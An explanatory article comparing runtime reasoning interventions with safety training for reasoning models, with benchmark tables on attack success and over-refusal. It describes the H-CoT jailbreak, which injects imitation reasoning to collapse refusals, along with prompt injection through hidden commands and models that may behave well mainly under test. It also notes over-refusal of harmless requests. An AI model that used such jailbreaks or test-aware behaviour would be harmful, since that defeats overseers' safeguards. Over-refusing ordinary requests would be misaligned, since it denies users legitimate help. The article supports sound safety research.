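# Runtime control of reasoning compared with safety training for reasoning models

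## How a reasoning model answers, and where safety measures can act

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In their survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) date the type from OpenAI's o1 series of 2024; DeepSeek-R1, Kimi 1.5 and QwQ came soon after. The written steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, make the model better at mathematics, programming and other work in which one result depends on another. They also often contain the point at which a response turns towards helping with a dangerous request or declining it.

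Developers have two broad ways to make such a model safer. Safety training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it behaves safely without outside help. Runtime intervention changes the model's reasoning while it runs, without changing the weights. The questions are which works better for which purposes, what drawbacks each has, and whether either changes the model's underlying dispositions or only its visible behaviour.

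### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model does this in two stages. A marker token opens the reasoning, the model writes its trace, another marker closes it, and the final answer follows. As *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) sets out, each token of the trace depends on the prompt and on the trace so far, and each token of the answer depends on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far. In terms of probabilities:

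p(trace, answer | prompt) = p(trace | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, trace)

The left side is the probability that the model, given this prompt, writes this particular trace and then this particular answer. The right side splits it into the probability of the trace and the probability of the answer given that trace. The equation is ordinary probability theory and holds for any text in two parts. Because the last term is conditional on the trace, changing the trace changes the probabilities of the possible answers, even though the model stays the same.

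Suppose a model faced with a harmful request writes a cautious trace 30% of the time and then refuses in 95% of those cases. The other 70% of the time, it writes a trace that plans how to help, and then refuses in only 10% of those cases. Overall, it refuses 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 36% of the time. If an outsider could put one of those cautious traces in place every time, the refusal rate would rise to 95%, because the model computes the same probabilities from the same text, whoever wrote it. In practice, an outsider usually supplies a sentence or two rather than a trace the model would have written itself, so the gain is harder to predict.

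The link between trace and answer is also looser than the example suggests. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent gap in which a model seems cautious in its reasoning but then gives an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues cite tests that found the opposite, with the trace often less safe than the answer. Making the trace safe therefore doesn't necessarily make the answer safe, and a safeguard that checks only the answer can miss harmful material in the trace.

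Safety measures usually have plenty of trace to work on. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and in its sample usage report, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens generated are reasoning. But the trace is only part of the model's computation, and that part may be shrinking. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking out of human view than earlier models did.

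### Changing the model or changing the run

A reasoning model uses weights and activations to generate each token. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are intermediate values that the network computes from the weights and the text so far, and they exist only while the model runs. A method that alters activations can therefore change a response without changing the weights.

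Training changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly combine the two, and Wang and colleagues describe rewards that depend on whether the final answer is correct, not on the steps used to reach it. Such a reward does not measure whether the model should have answered at all, and training for reasoning can weaken a model's existing safety. Safety training uses the same methods, mainly to teach refusal, which means declining to do what the user asked.

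Xu and colleagues formally distinguish training-time alignment, which replaces the model's parameters for all later responses, from inference-time alignment, which keeps the parameters and puts a defending mechanism around the model during use. In the equation above, training can shift both terms on the right for every prompt at once. A runtime intervention affects one response at a time, by rewriting part of the trace or disturbing the activations that produce the next token.

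*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* calls fine-tuning "more destructive" because it modifies the entire model. This criticism is partly fair, since a change meant for weapons questions may also affect algebra. But modifying the model also has the advantage that the trained behaviour is present wherever someone runs those weights, whereas a runtime safeguard protects only systems whose operators turn it on.

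### Two requests

A user who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program that has hung, and should get a one-line command. Only the word "kill" in the question is alarming. A user who asks for working instructions for a weapon meant to injure a crowd should get a refusal. A badly aligned reasoning model can get both wrong. In its reasoning trace, it can treat the weapon as an engineering problem and start to plan, and it can dwell on the word "kill" in the Python question and then apologize instead of answering.

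Runtime methods act after the request arrives. Text insertion adds words to the trace, often at the very start, such as "I am a safe and responsible assistant", an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*. After the weapon request, this sentence makes the following tokens more likely to address the harm. After the Python question, it has little benefit and may turn a borderline case into a refusal. Activation steering instead pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction as it writes, for instance one that researchers have linked to refusal. It carries the same risk if it pushes equally hard on every request. An operator can also use best-of-N, which samples several responses and keeps the one rated highest by a safety scorer, a separate model. This prevents a harmful answer to the weapon request if at least one sample is a refusal and the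 scorer picks it. On the Python question, a scorer that rates only harmlessness has no basis for rating the command above the apology.

Safety training happens before either user types anything. With SFT, developers collect examples that pair reasoning that identifies a dangerous aim with a refusal, and others that pair reasoning that identifies a process as software with a helpful answer. With RL, they reward the model's own attempts when it handles such cases correctly. Deliberative alignment teaches the model to recall a written safety policy and reason from it, so that it can work out why the weapon request falls under a rule and the Python question does not. Process supervision rewards or corrects individual reasoning steps, such as identifying what "kill" refers to. Nobody intervenes when the real Python question arrives, so the response depends on whether the model applies what it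 learned from the training examples.

### The two error rates

Researchers count the two kinds of mistake separately. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts with which the model complies. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. Lower is better for both. Imagine a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and two safeguards, A and B:

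| | Harmful prompts answered | ASR | Harmless prompts refused | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60 | 30% | 10 | 5% |
| Safeguard A | 10 | 5% | 14 | 7% |
| Safeguard B | 10 | 5% | 90 | 45% |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |

Neither ASR nor ORR means much without the other. A and B have equally good ASRs, but a program that only prints "I can't help with that" would have a better ASR than both, and the model with no safeguard has the best ORR.

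A little algebra makes the point sharper. Suppose a safeguard ignores the content of the prompt and refuses at random with probability q. Its ASR is then 1 − q and its ORR is q, and the two always add up to 100%. Anyone can buy a lower ASR at that rate of exchange. What takes skill is to bring the sum down. In the table the sum is 35% with no safeguard and 12% with A, but 50% with B, which tells harmful prompts from harmless ones less well than the unprotected model did. (The sum gives both mistakes equal weight. An operator who fears a weapon more than an annoyed programmer may reasonably choose other weights, but still needs both figures to do so.)

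*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports that inserted text raised DeepSeek-R1 models' refusals of unsafe prompts by up to 40% on XSTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous. How useful this large gain is depends on how often the models still answered the harmless prompts. ASR also depends on whether the harmful prompts are plain requests or jailbreaks, which disguise the request or manipulate the model into complying. A model that does well on plain requests can do very badly on jailbreaks. A comparison between two methods is sound only if both are tested on the same prompts and the same judge decides what counts as compliance.

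### Who can reach the reasoning

Anyone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run them can use every method described so far. This includes the companies that build closed models and anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company typically get the text of the reasoning trace but not the activations. Fireworks AI, one such host, provides the reasoning as an ordinary text field, and customers who build their messages by hand must include it for the model to have access to its earlier reasoning. According to a user thread on OpenAI's forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, the company's open-weight gpt-oss model also gives full access to the reasoning text.

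According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation as of November 2026, no setting on its closed models returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get a summary written by a different model, or nothing. Each block of reasoning comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which customers must pass back unchanged while the model is using tools. They may leave out some reasoning from earlier turns, but they may not edit or rearrange the blocks in the latest one, and the server ignores any text they add to an empty block. An older technique, prefilling, let customers write the opening of the model's reply. Claude 4.6 and later models reject it with an error, and Anthropic points customers of its Claude Fable 5.1 model to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as a replacement.

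OpenAI and Google have similar rules. OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form by default and tells customers to preserve the history that produced it. For its Gemini 3 series, Google offers summaries, encrypted "thought signatures" and a setting for how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also describes a feature that lets customers send new instructions while the model is working, but it only slightly resembles runtime intervention. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the feature accepts only user messages, and the server finishes the item in progress before it starts a continuation that includes the update. The model therefore receives the new text as a user message, whereas text insertion places words inside the trace, where they count as the model's own reasoning.

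Providers have a reason to restrict access to the trace. Anthropic says that its summaries prevent misuse, and if defenders could edit the trace, attackers could too. Wang and colleagues describe a jailbreak, H-CoT, that injects text imitating the reasoning a model produces when it is already carrying out the task. It reduced refusal rates from 98% to below 2% across OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

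A customer of a closed model can still put safeguards around it. Xu and colleagues designed one that needs no access to weights, activations or token probabilities. A separate defender examines each request and either blocks it or places a written risk report before it in the prompt. This lowered the attack success rate in their tests on two sets of harmful prompts and five families of jailbreak. The defender changes what the model reads before it starts to reason, but does not intervene in the reasoning itself. Only the developer can intervene directly in a closed model's reasoning trace or activations. Only the developer can do safety training too, except through any fine-tuning it sells to customers. Independent researchers have therefore done most of their published experiments on open-weight models, and it is often unknown how far the results hold for the largest closed models.

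### Grounds for comparison

A comparison starts with the two error rates. ASR needs to be measured under attacks that the safeguard's designers did not anticipate, because robustness to familiar attacks is easy to achieve. Compute also matters, since most of the cost of safety training is paid once, while extra samples, longer traces and safety scorers add cost and delay to every request. Either approach can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks; safety training, for example, can reduce accuracy in mathematics and code.

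Developers update their models often, and safety measures differ in how well they carry over. Later training may overwrite safety that earlier training put into the weights. An inserted sentence is easy to reuse with a new model, but that model may respond to it differently. A steering direction is specific to one model's activations, so developers may have to find it again after an update.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a method changes the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across situations, including those where a given safeguard is absent. Runtime intervention alone does not, by definition, change the weights, so they are the same as before once it is switched off. Safety training does change the weights, so it can in principle change the disposition. But it may also produce a model that behaves well mainly when it detects that it is being tested, and a low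 ASR on a benchmark could result from either.

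## Inserting text into the reasoning

Adding text to the reasoning trace is the simplest runtime intervention to try. The methods differ mainly in what text they add, when they add it and how they avoid disrupting responses to harmless requests.

### Thinking Intervention

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* describes a general version of this idea, in which a function runs alongside the model. Before each new token, the function receives the prompt and the trace so far. It returns either a signal to leave the trace unchanged, after which the model writes its next token as usual, or a new trace that replaces the old one. The function can insert text by returning the old trace with a sentence added, or revise the reasoning by changing the earlier wording.

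Most of the experiments use a simple version, in which software compares the latest words of the trace with a short list of trigger strings and adds a fixed sentence when it finds a match. The matching takes almost no computation. The choice of trigger determines where the sentence goes. The marker that opens the reasoning puts it at the very start, words such as "wait" or "Hmm" put it at a transition, where the model is already reconsidering, and the marker that closes the reasoning puts it just before the answer.

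The researchers worked mainly with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are existing Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate R1's outputs. These have 7 to 70 billion parameters, far fewer than R1. The safety sentence placed at the start was "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", which does not mention danger or refusal.

On XSTest, the Qwen-based R1 models answered nearly all of the 250 harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the 200 harmful ones. The inserted sentence raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. The 14B and 32B models lost less than 2 points of compliance with harmless requests, while the 7B model lost more. For the 32B model, the ASR (the share of harmful requests that did not get a full refusal) fell from over 80% to around 40%, while the ORR hardly rose. The model therefore got better at telling harmful requests from harmless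 ones and did not simply refuse more. When the researchers also put a prompt ranking safety above helpfulness before the request, the 32B model refused about 75% of harmful requests and answered about 95% of harmless ones.

SORRY-Bench is a broader set of 450 unsafe requests in 45 categories. Insertion raised refusal rates by 10 to 25 percentage points on the R1-distilled models and by 5 to 15 points on QwQ-32B, a separately trained reasoning model that was safer to begin with. Combined with the standard safety prompt of Meta's Llama 2, insertion raised the 32B R1-distilled model's refusal rate to about 87%, nearly 20 points higher than with the prompt alone and higher than the rates of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. The benchmark has no harmless requests, so it can't measure whether insertion also makes models refuse those.

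The same technique helps models ignore instructions hidden in data. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes and the notes contain a stray command, the model should ignore it. The SEP benchmark tests this with innocuous commands, and its robustness score is the share that the model ignores. Inserting a sentence about following only the instructions in the task raised the 32B model's robustness from 34.8% to 50.2% with no loss of quality on the main task, though the model still obeyed about half of the stray commands.

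The researchers use attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, to explain why a sentence should work better inside the trace than in the prompt. Their attention maps show the reasoning drawing mostly on earlier reasoning and only a little on the prompt. The SEP results only partly support this explanation. On the 32B R1 model, a reminder in the prompt achieved 46.2%, not far behind the inserted sentence. On QwQ-32B, the prompt reminder did better, with 36.2% against 31.4%. Using both gave the best robustness on all six models, including 66.4% on the 32B R1 model, so insertion seems to supplement a good prompt rather than replace it.

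### Early text and short text

Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning worked best. With a safety reminder also in the prompt, the 32B model refused about 70% of XSTest's harmful requests when the sentence came first and about 50% when it came later. It complied with about 96% of harmless requests when the sentence came first and about 98% when it came later. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* calls this a trade-off, but refusing 20 points more of the harmful requests in exchange for 2 points of compliance is a very good trade. On SORRY-Bench, inserting the sentence later lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 points.

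The researchers hypothesize that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found evidence for this in four other open-weight models, reported in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each trace at 20% of its length, 40% and so on, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If the decision were still open at a given cut, some of those responses would refuse and others would comply. On a scale from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split, disagreement was already below 0.2 at the first cut, where 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. A sentence inserted halfway through therefore usually has to change an outcome that is already settled.

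Ri and colleagues could also predict whether the model would refuse or comply from its internal state at the first token of the trace, with an accuracy of 76% to 88% when refusals and compliances counted equally. Inserting a sentence early could still change the outcome, because the prediction is for a model left alone, and the insertion changes the text from which the model computes everything that follows.

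The Thinking Intervention paper also tested a longer instruction that disavowed harmful content and ended "So I need to verify the dangerousness of the user's request." Compared with the short sentence, it raised refusals of harmful requests on XSTest by about 10 points but lowered compliance with harmless requests by more than 10. The sum of the two error rates did not fall, so the longer text made the model more suspicious overall without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

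### SafeThink

A fixed sentence goes into every trace, whether or not anything is wrong with it. SafeThink adds text only when a safety scorer objects. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, designed it for reasoning models that accept images as well as text. It works through the trace one step at a time:

1. The model proposes the next reasoning step.
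2. The scorer rates the trace up to and including that step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at or above a threshold τ, the step stays and the model moves on.
4. If the score is below τ, the software discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples new candidates for the step.

The main experiments set τ to 0, used Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the scorer, and sampled three candidates at a time. Ghosal and colleagues aimed to meet this threshold rather than maximize safety, an approach they call "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They had GPT-4 judge responses across the range of scores. The share judged safe rose steeply as scores increased to 0, then levelled off at about 90%, so aiming for higher scores would have added little safety.

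The choice of phrase is a small optimization problem. A good phrase makes a safe next step likely, and otherwise changes the model's reasoning as little as possible. The first requirement is a condition on probability:

P(score of next step ≥ τ | prompt, trace so far, phrase) ≥ ρ

Here ρ is the required chance of a safe step, and the researchers estimate the left side by sampling steps and counting how many clear the threshold. Among the phrases that meet the condition, the best is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

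D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)]

P(z) is the probability of next step z with the phrase inserted, Q(z) is its probability without the phrase, and the sum is over all possible steps. The divergence is zero if the phrase changes nothing and grows as P and Q differ more. In an invented example, ρ is 0.9. "Wait, think again" yields a safe step 20% of the time and has a divergence of 0.1. "Wait, think safely" yields one 95% of the time, with a divergence of 0.4, and "I must refuse" yields one 100% of the time, with a divergence of 3. The first phrase fails the condition, and the second is better than the third because it changes the reasoning less.

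GPT-4 read unsafe traces and suggested short corrective phrases, which the researchers compared in advance. Phrases such as "Wait, think again" left scores below the threshold, so a pause alone was not enough. Phrases that mentioned safety did much better. "Wait, think safely" had the highest safety score and a low divergence, so SafeThink used it everywhere.

On Hades, a benchmark that pairs harmful instructions with images designed to get them past a model's safeguards, SafeThink reduced the ASR of R1-Onevision, a 7B model, from 69.07% to 5.65%. The model's ASR had been 19.13% before its developers trained it for reasoning. An attack counted as successful if harmful content appeared in either the trace or the answer in any of three attempts. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. A stricter threshold of 0.3 reduced R1-Onevision's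 accuracy to 61.4% because it triggered needless interventions. MathVista problems rarely sound dangerous, so good accuracy on them is no substitute for measuring the ORR on prompts like those in XSTest.

Ghosal and colleagues also varied how long SafeThink was active. In three pairings of model and benchmark, letting it act only in the first one to three reasoning steps sharply reduced the ASR, and further steps added little. This agrees with the results on early insertion. Intervening only in early steps also limits side effects, because the total divergence from the model's normal behaviour cannot exceed the sum of the divergences at the steps SafeThink altered.

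### Why more samples did not help

Ghosal and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling without the inserted phrase on Hades with three models. They sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the one with the highest score from a safety scorer. The score stayed below the threshold even with 20 candidates, whereas two could be enough when the phrase was included.

The difference arises because inserted text changes what the model is likely to write, while best-of-N only selects from what it is already likely to write. If each sample has probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of N samples is safe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a jailbreak has pushed p down to 0.1%, twenty samples contain a safe step only about 2% of the time, so the scorer usually has no safe step to choose. If the inserted phrase raises p to 80%, two samples contain a safe step 96% of the time.

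Ghosal and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning had not erased safe behaviour but had made it very improbable under attack. The result fits that view, since three words could hardly have taught the models what a safe response looks like. The result does not count against best-of-N in general, because a model might refuse a plain harmful request one time in five, and 20 samples would then almost always include a refusal.

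### One trace under both methods

Take again the user who asks how to kill a Python process. Left alone, a model might reason in three steps:

1. The user wants to stop a Python program that has hung.
2. They need its process ID, which they can look up with a command.
3. The kill command will then end it.

Under Thinking Intervention, the software detects the marker that opens the reasoning and inserts "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" before step 1. This sentence has nothing to do with Python, and the model will probably write much the same steps after it, as the small loss of compliance on XSTest suggests. The longer instruction is riskier because it has the model state that it will check how dangerous the request is, which naturally leads to a discussion of the danger of killing. That discussion may lead a small model to refuse, though a capable one can dismiss the danger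 in a line.

Under SafeThink, the scorer might rate the trace 0.9 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.6 after the third. All three scores are above 0, so the software doesn't insert the phrase "Wait, think safely". Suppose instead that the scorer wrongly gives the third step −0.2 because it contains the word "kill". The software then discards the step, inserts the phrase and samples again. In one candidate step, the model might write that the command only stops a program on the user's own computer. If the scorer accepts that step, the user still gets the right answer after a short delay. But if the model treats the phrase as a hint to refuse, the scorer's error leads to an over-refusal.

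### Using the model's own signals

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduces Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), which uses the model as its own judge, whereas SafeThink needs a second model. After every 32 tokens, the software temporarily adds a line about checking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, then compares the model's probabilities for "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the check and generation continues. If "harmful" is more likely, the software goes back to the last point that passed and either samples a new continuation or substitutes a safe reply.

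Phan and colleagues tested PSR on ordinary language models, not reasoning models, so it checked the answer as the model wrote it. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, a single check reduced the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 11.1%, and checking to the end of the text reduced it to 5.9%. Accuracy on school mathematics did not fall. PSR is less effective when the model does not recognize content as harmful. Against CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that disguises requests as code, continual checking only reduced the ASR from 96% to 61%. A model that judges its own text misses the same harmful content that it failed to recognize while writing, which a separate scorer might catch.

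SafeRemind relies on a less direct signal. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, measure how certain the model is about its next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. SafeRemind computes H at the end of each paragraph of the trace and inserts a reminder if H is below 0.5. It inserts at most one reminder per trace. If only two tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.5 would mean a split of about 80 to 20, using natural logarithms.

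Kim and colleagues intervene when the model is confident, as measured by low entropy. They studied 87 traces that DeepSeek-R1 7B, one of the distilled models, wrote in response to harmful requests. Paragraphs questioning whether a request was safe often led to a refusal, and they tended to follow moments of low entropy. Average entropy was 1.30 before these paragraphs and 1.47 before other types. The researchers interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is settling on a course, which makes it a good time for a reminder. This is plausible but thinly supported, because the difference is modest and entropy can also be low when the next few words are formulaic. Low entropy also doesn't indicate harm, so a model that is confidently explaining how to stop a Python process may get a reminder it does not need.

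Kim and colleagues compared their timing with fixed positions on the same 7B model:

| Position of the reminder | Safe responses to harmful prompts (JailbreakBench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
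| In the reasoning, at low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Adding the reminder to the reasoning only when entropy was low, rather than always, lowered safety by 10 points but recovered most of the lost mathematics performance and avoided over a third of the wrongful refusals. Refusals of harmless prompts were still more than four times as common as with no reminder. This count may be somewhat off because it relied on keywords such as "illegal", which can also appear in a helpful answer. Independent tests by Ri and colleagues likewise found that such runtime methods, including PSR and SafeRemind, either had little effect or reduced ASR but increased over-refusal.

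The loss is much larger than the 2 points that the larger models lost under Thinking Intervention, and SafeRemind's wording probably explains part of the difference. Its reminder asks whether the request is harmful, lists 14 categories that include "overly specialized advice" and "sexual content", and tells the model that it must not respond if any applies. A question about what crack cocaine is can easily seem to fall into one of these categories.

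Selective intervention also helps with methods that do more damage. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of tokens that a deliberately unsafe model favours. Applied at full strength to every token, it left 6.6% of responses harmful and made the responses so poor that they almost never beat a reference model's. The researchers then applied it only after a guard model had flagged the text and the last 40 tokens were deleted. Harmful responses fell to 4.6%, and the responses won about half of their comparisons. Replacing contrastive decoding with a short self-criticism, which the model wrote and then continued from, gave similar safety and slightly better responses. These tests, too, used an ordinary language model.

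### Where insertion fails

SafeThink can only correct reasoning that its scorer flags. GPT-4 classified about one in ten of the responses that scored above the threshold as unsafe, and SafeThink would have left the reasoning behind such responses uncorrected. Replacing the scorer, Llama Guard 3, with Qwen3Guard made little difference to the results, so the method does not depend on one particular scorer. But scorers can disagree widely. When Kim and colleagues gave two versions of Llama Guard the same responses, which DeepSeek-R1 7B had generated without a defense, version 3 rated 53% safe and version 4 rated 73% safe. An operator who changes the scorer may have to adjust the threshold.

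The wording matters just as much. SafeThink's phrase did well on samples held out from the selection process, but these came from the same four benchmarks as the samples used to choose it, so its performance on unfamiliar attacks is less certain. SafeRemind's list of forbidden categories closely resembles the one that Llama Guard 3, the main safety measure, uses to classify harm, so the reminder gave the model something close to the criteria by which its responses would be judged. When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, only 68% of its responses were safe, compared with 90% with the fixed text. The researchers found that these reminders were often ambiguous in tone because the harmful request influenced how the model wrote them.

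Kim and colleagues found that SafeRemind held up well against four kinds of jailbreak, but they had developed the attack prompts against the undefended model. An attacker who can test prompts against the defended model could search for ones that avoid triggering the scorer or lead the model to generate reasons for ignoring the reminder.

Finally, the model may not act on the inserted text. Ghosal and colleagues show a trace in which a model began with "Let's think about safety first", the fixed opening of a method called SafePath, and then planned how to hide malicious code in a file. With SafeThink, the model declined the same request, but only after "Wait, think safely" was inserted twice. After the first insertion, it only considered whether the accompanying image was a metaphor for the attack.

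## Steering the model's internal activations while it reasons

Text insertion depends on the model acting on the added words, whereas activation steering directly changes the numbers from which the model computes its next token. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this list is about 4,000 numbers long and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some behaviours, including refusal, correspond roughly to a direction in this space. Moving the point along the refusal direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving it the opposite way makes refusal less likely.

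### Building and applying a steering vector

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, record the hidden state at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean hidden state on safe examples − mean hidden state on unsafe examples

Averaging cancels most of what varies within each set, such as topic and phrasing, and the subtraction keeps whatever separates the two sets. Ideally that is only safety, but if the unsafe examples also happen to be longer or ruder, v will partly encode length or rudeness. Researchers often rescale v to a length of 1. They then add it to the hidden state at the same layer while the model runs:

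h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Later layers compute from the altered state.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two safe examples give (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 5). Two unsafe ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so rescaling gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces the state (1, 2), close to the unsafe average, and steering moves it as follows:

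| α | New state | Distance to safe average | Distance to unsafe average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | (1.3, 2.4) | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | (3.4, 5.2) | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 20 | (13, 18) | 15.8 | 20.8 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the state has hardly moved, and the model would probably still comply. At 4, the state is among the safe examples. At 20, it is still closer to the safe average than to the unsafe one, but far from any state the later layers processed during training, so the model may produce repetitive or incoherent text.

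Steering that suits one request can be wrong for another. If the question about killing a Python process produces the state (3, 5), that state is at a distance of 1 from the safe average. Steering with α = 4 moves it to (5.4, 8.2), at a distance of 3.5. This is a reason to steer only when the state looks unsafe.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in one 8B reasoning model depends on both its activations and its written reasoning trace, so steering the activations has much less effect if the trace stays fixed.

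### Unsafe traces with safe answers, and the reverse

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each. Two of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored every reasoning trace and answer, including their own, against 20 safety principles on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). A trace or answer counted as unsafe if it scored at least 4 on any principle.

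The researchers call an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a "leak". In one example, a user asked how to poison someone's food. In its trace, GLM-Z1-9B considered substances and ways to avoid detection, but it then refused and recommended contacting the emergency services. They call a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer an "escape". When a user asked the same model for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2, it reasoned harmlessly about the game's setting and then gave instructions for real weapons.

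Traces were less safe than answers on average in all 15 models. Most responses scored low at both stages, so the largest average gap was only about 0.03 points. The concern is a small number of severe cases.

A safeguard needs a score for each stage. After a leak, the harmful material still reaches any person or tool with access to the trace, and a monitor that reads only the trace will miss an escape.

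### Steering only when the state looks unsafe

Li, Hou and colleagues also built a steering vector for each of the 20 principles, in a method they call adaptive multi-principle steering. For each principle k, the software compares the current state h with the average safe and unsafe states:

g_k = (distance from h to the safe average) − (distance from h to the unsafe average)

A positive g_k means that h is closer to the unsafe average. The software adds the vector v_k only if g_k exceeds a margin δ:

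h becomes h + α × (sum of v_k over every k with g_k > δ)

In the two-number example with δ = 0, the harmful request has g = 4.2 − 1.0 = 3.2, so its state gets the push. The Python question has g = 1.0 − 4.5 = −3.5, so its state stays the same. The best version read and changed the state once, at the last layer, after the model processed the prompt and before it wrote any of the trace.

The researchers tested three open models on about 2,000 new prompts from the sources they had used to build the vectors, and about 2,000 from other sources:

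| Model | Prompt sources | Unsafe traces, before and after | Unsafe answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Same | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Same | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Same | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Other | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Other | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Other | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

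Every count fell, but by different amounts. On prompts from the same sources, MiMo's unsafe traces fell by 77% and its unsafe answers by only 24%. At most 54 of the 161 remaining unsafe answers could have followed an unsafe trace, so at least 107 followed a safe one. Scoring only the traces would have made the method look about three times as effective as it was on answers.

Steering worked better with the condition on g_k than without it. In a smaller test, conditional steering lowered the 1.5B model's unsafe rate by 45 percentage points, while applying all 20 vectors every time lowered it by only 5. For the 7B model, the reductions were 40 and 25 points. One likely reason is that the vectors' effects add up, so 20 vectors pointing in similar directions can move the state up to 20 times as far as one. A steering strength of α = 2 worked best, while weaker steering did little and 2.5 lost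 part of the gain. Steering repeatedly over the opening tokens sometimes made the 7B model write degenerate text that still received a good safety score, so a low ASR can come from a broken model.

The 7B DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three tests of general ability, while MiMo lost more. The researchers did not report an over-refusal rate, so it is unclear whether the method makes the models refuse harmless requests like the Python question.

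### A constant push on top of a safety prompt

In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach and steer every response, whatever the prompt. They add to each prompt a reminder to be responsible, then push the hidden state further in the direction the reminder already moves it. To find this direction, they ran 1,000 harmful prompts with and without the reminder and subtracted the average hidden state without it from the average with it. Because both averages come from the same prompts, differences in topic largely cancel.

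The aim is to close what the researchers call the awareness-compliance gap, in which a model notes that a request is harmful and then carries it out anyway. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These are results for the 8B model:

| Test | No safeguard | Reminder only | Reminder and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful requests (ASR) | 35.5% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak, jailbreaks (ASR) | 40.3% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
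| FORTRESS, security risks (ASR) | 52.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| XSTest (F1 score, higher is better) | 0.831 | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| MATH-500 (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.0% | 90.2% |

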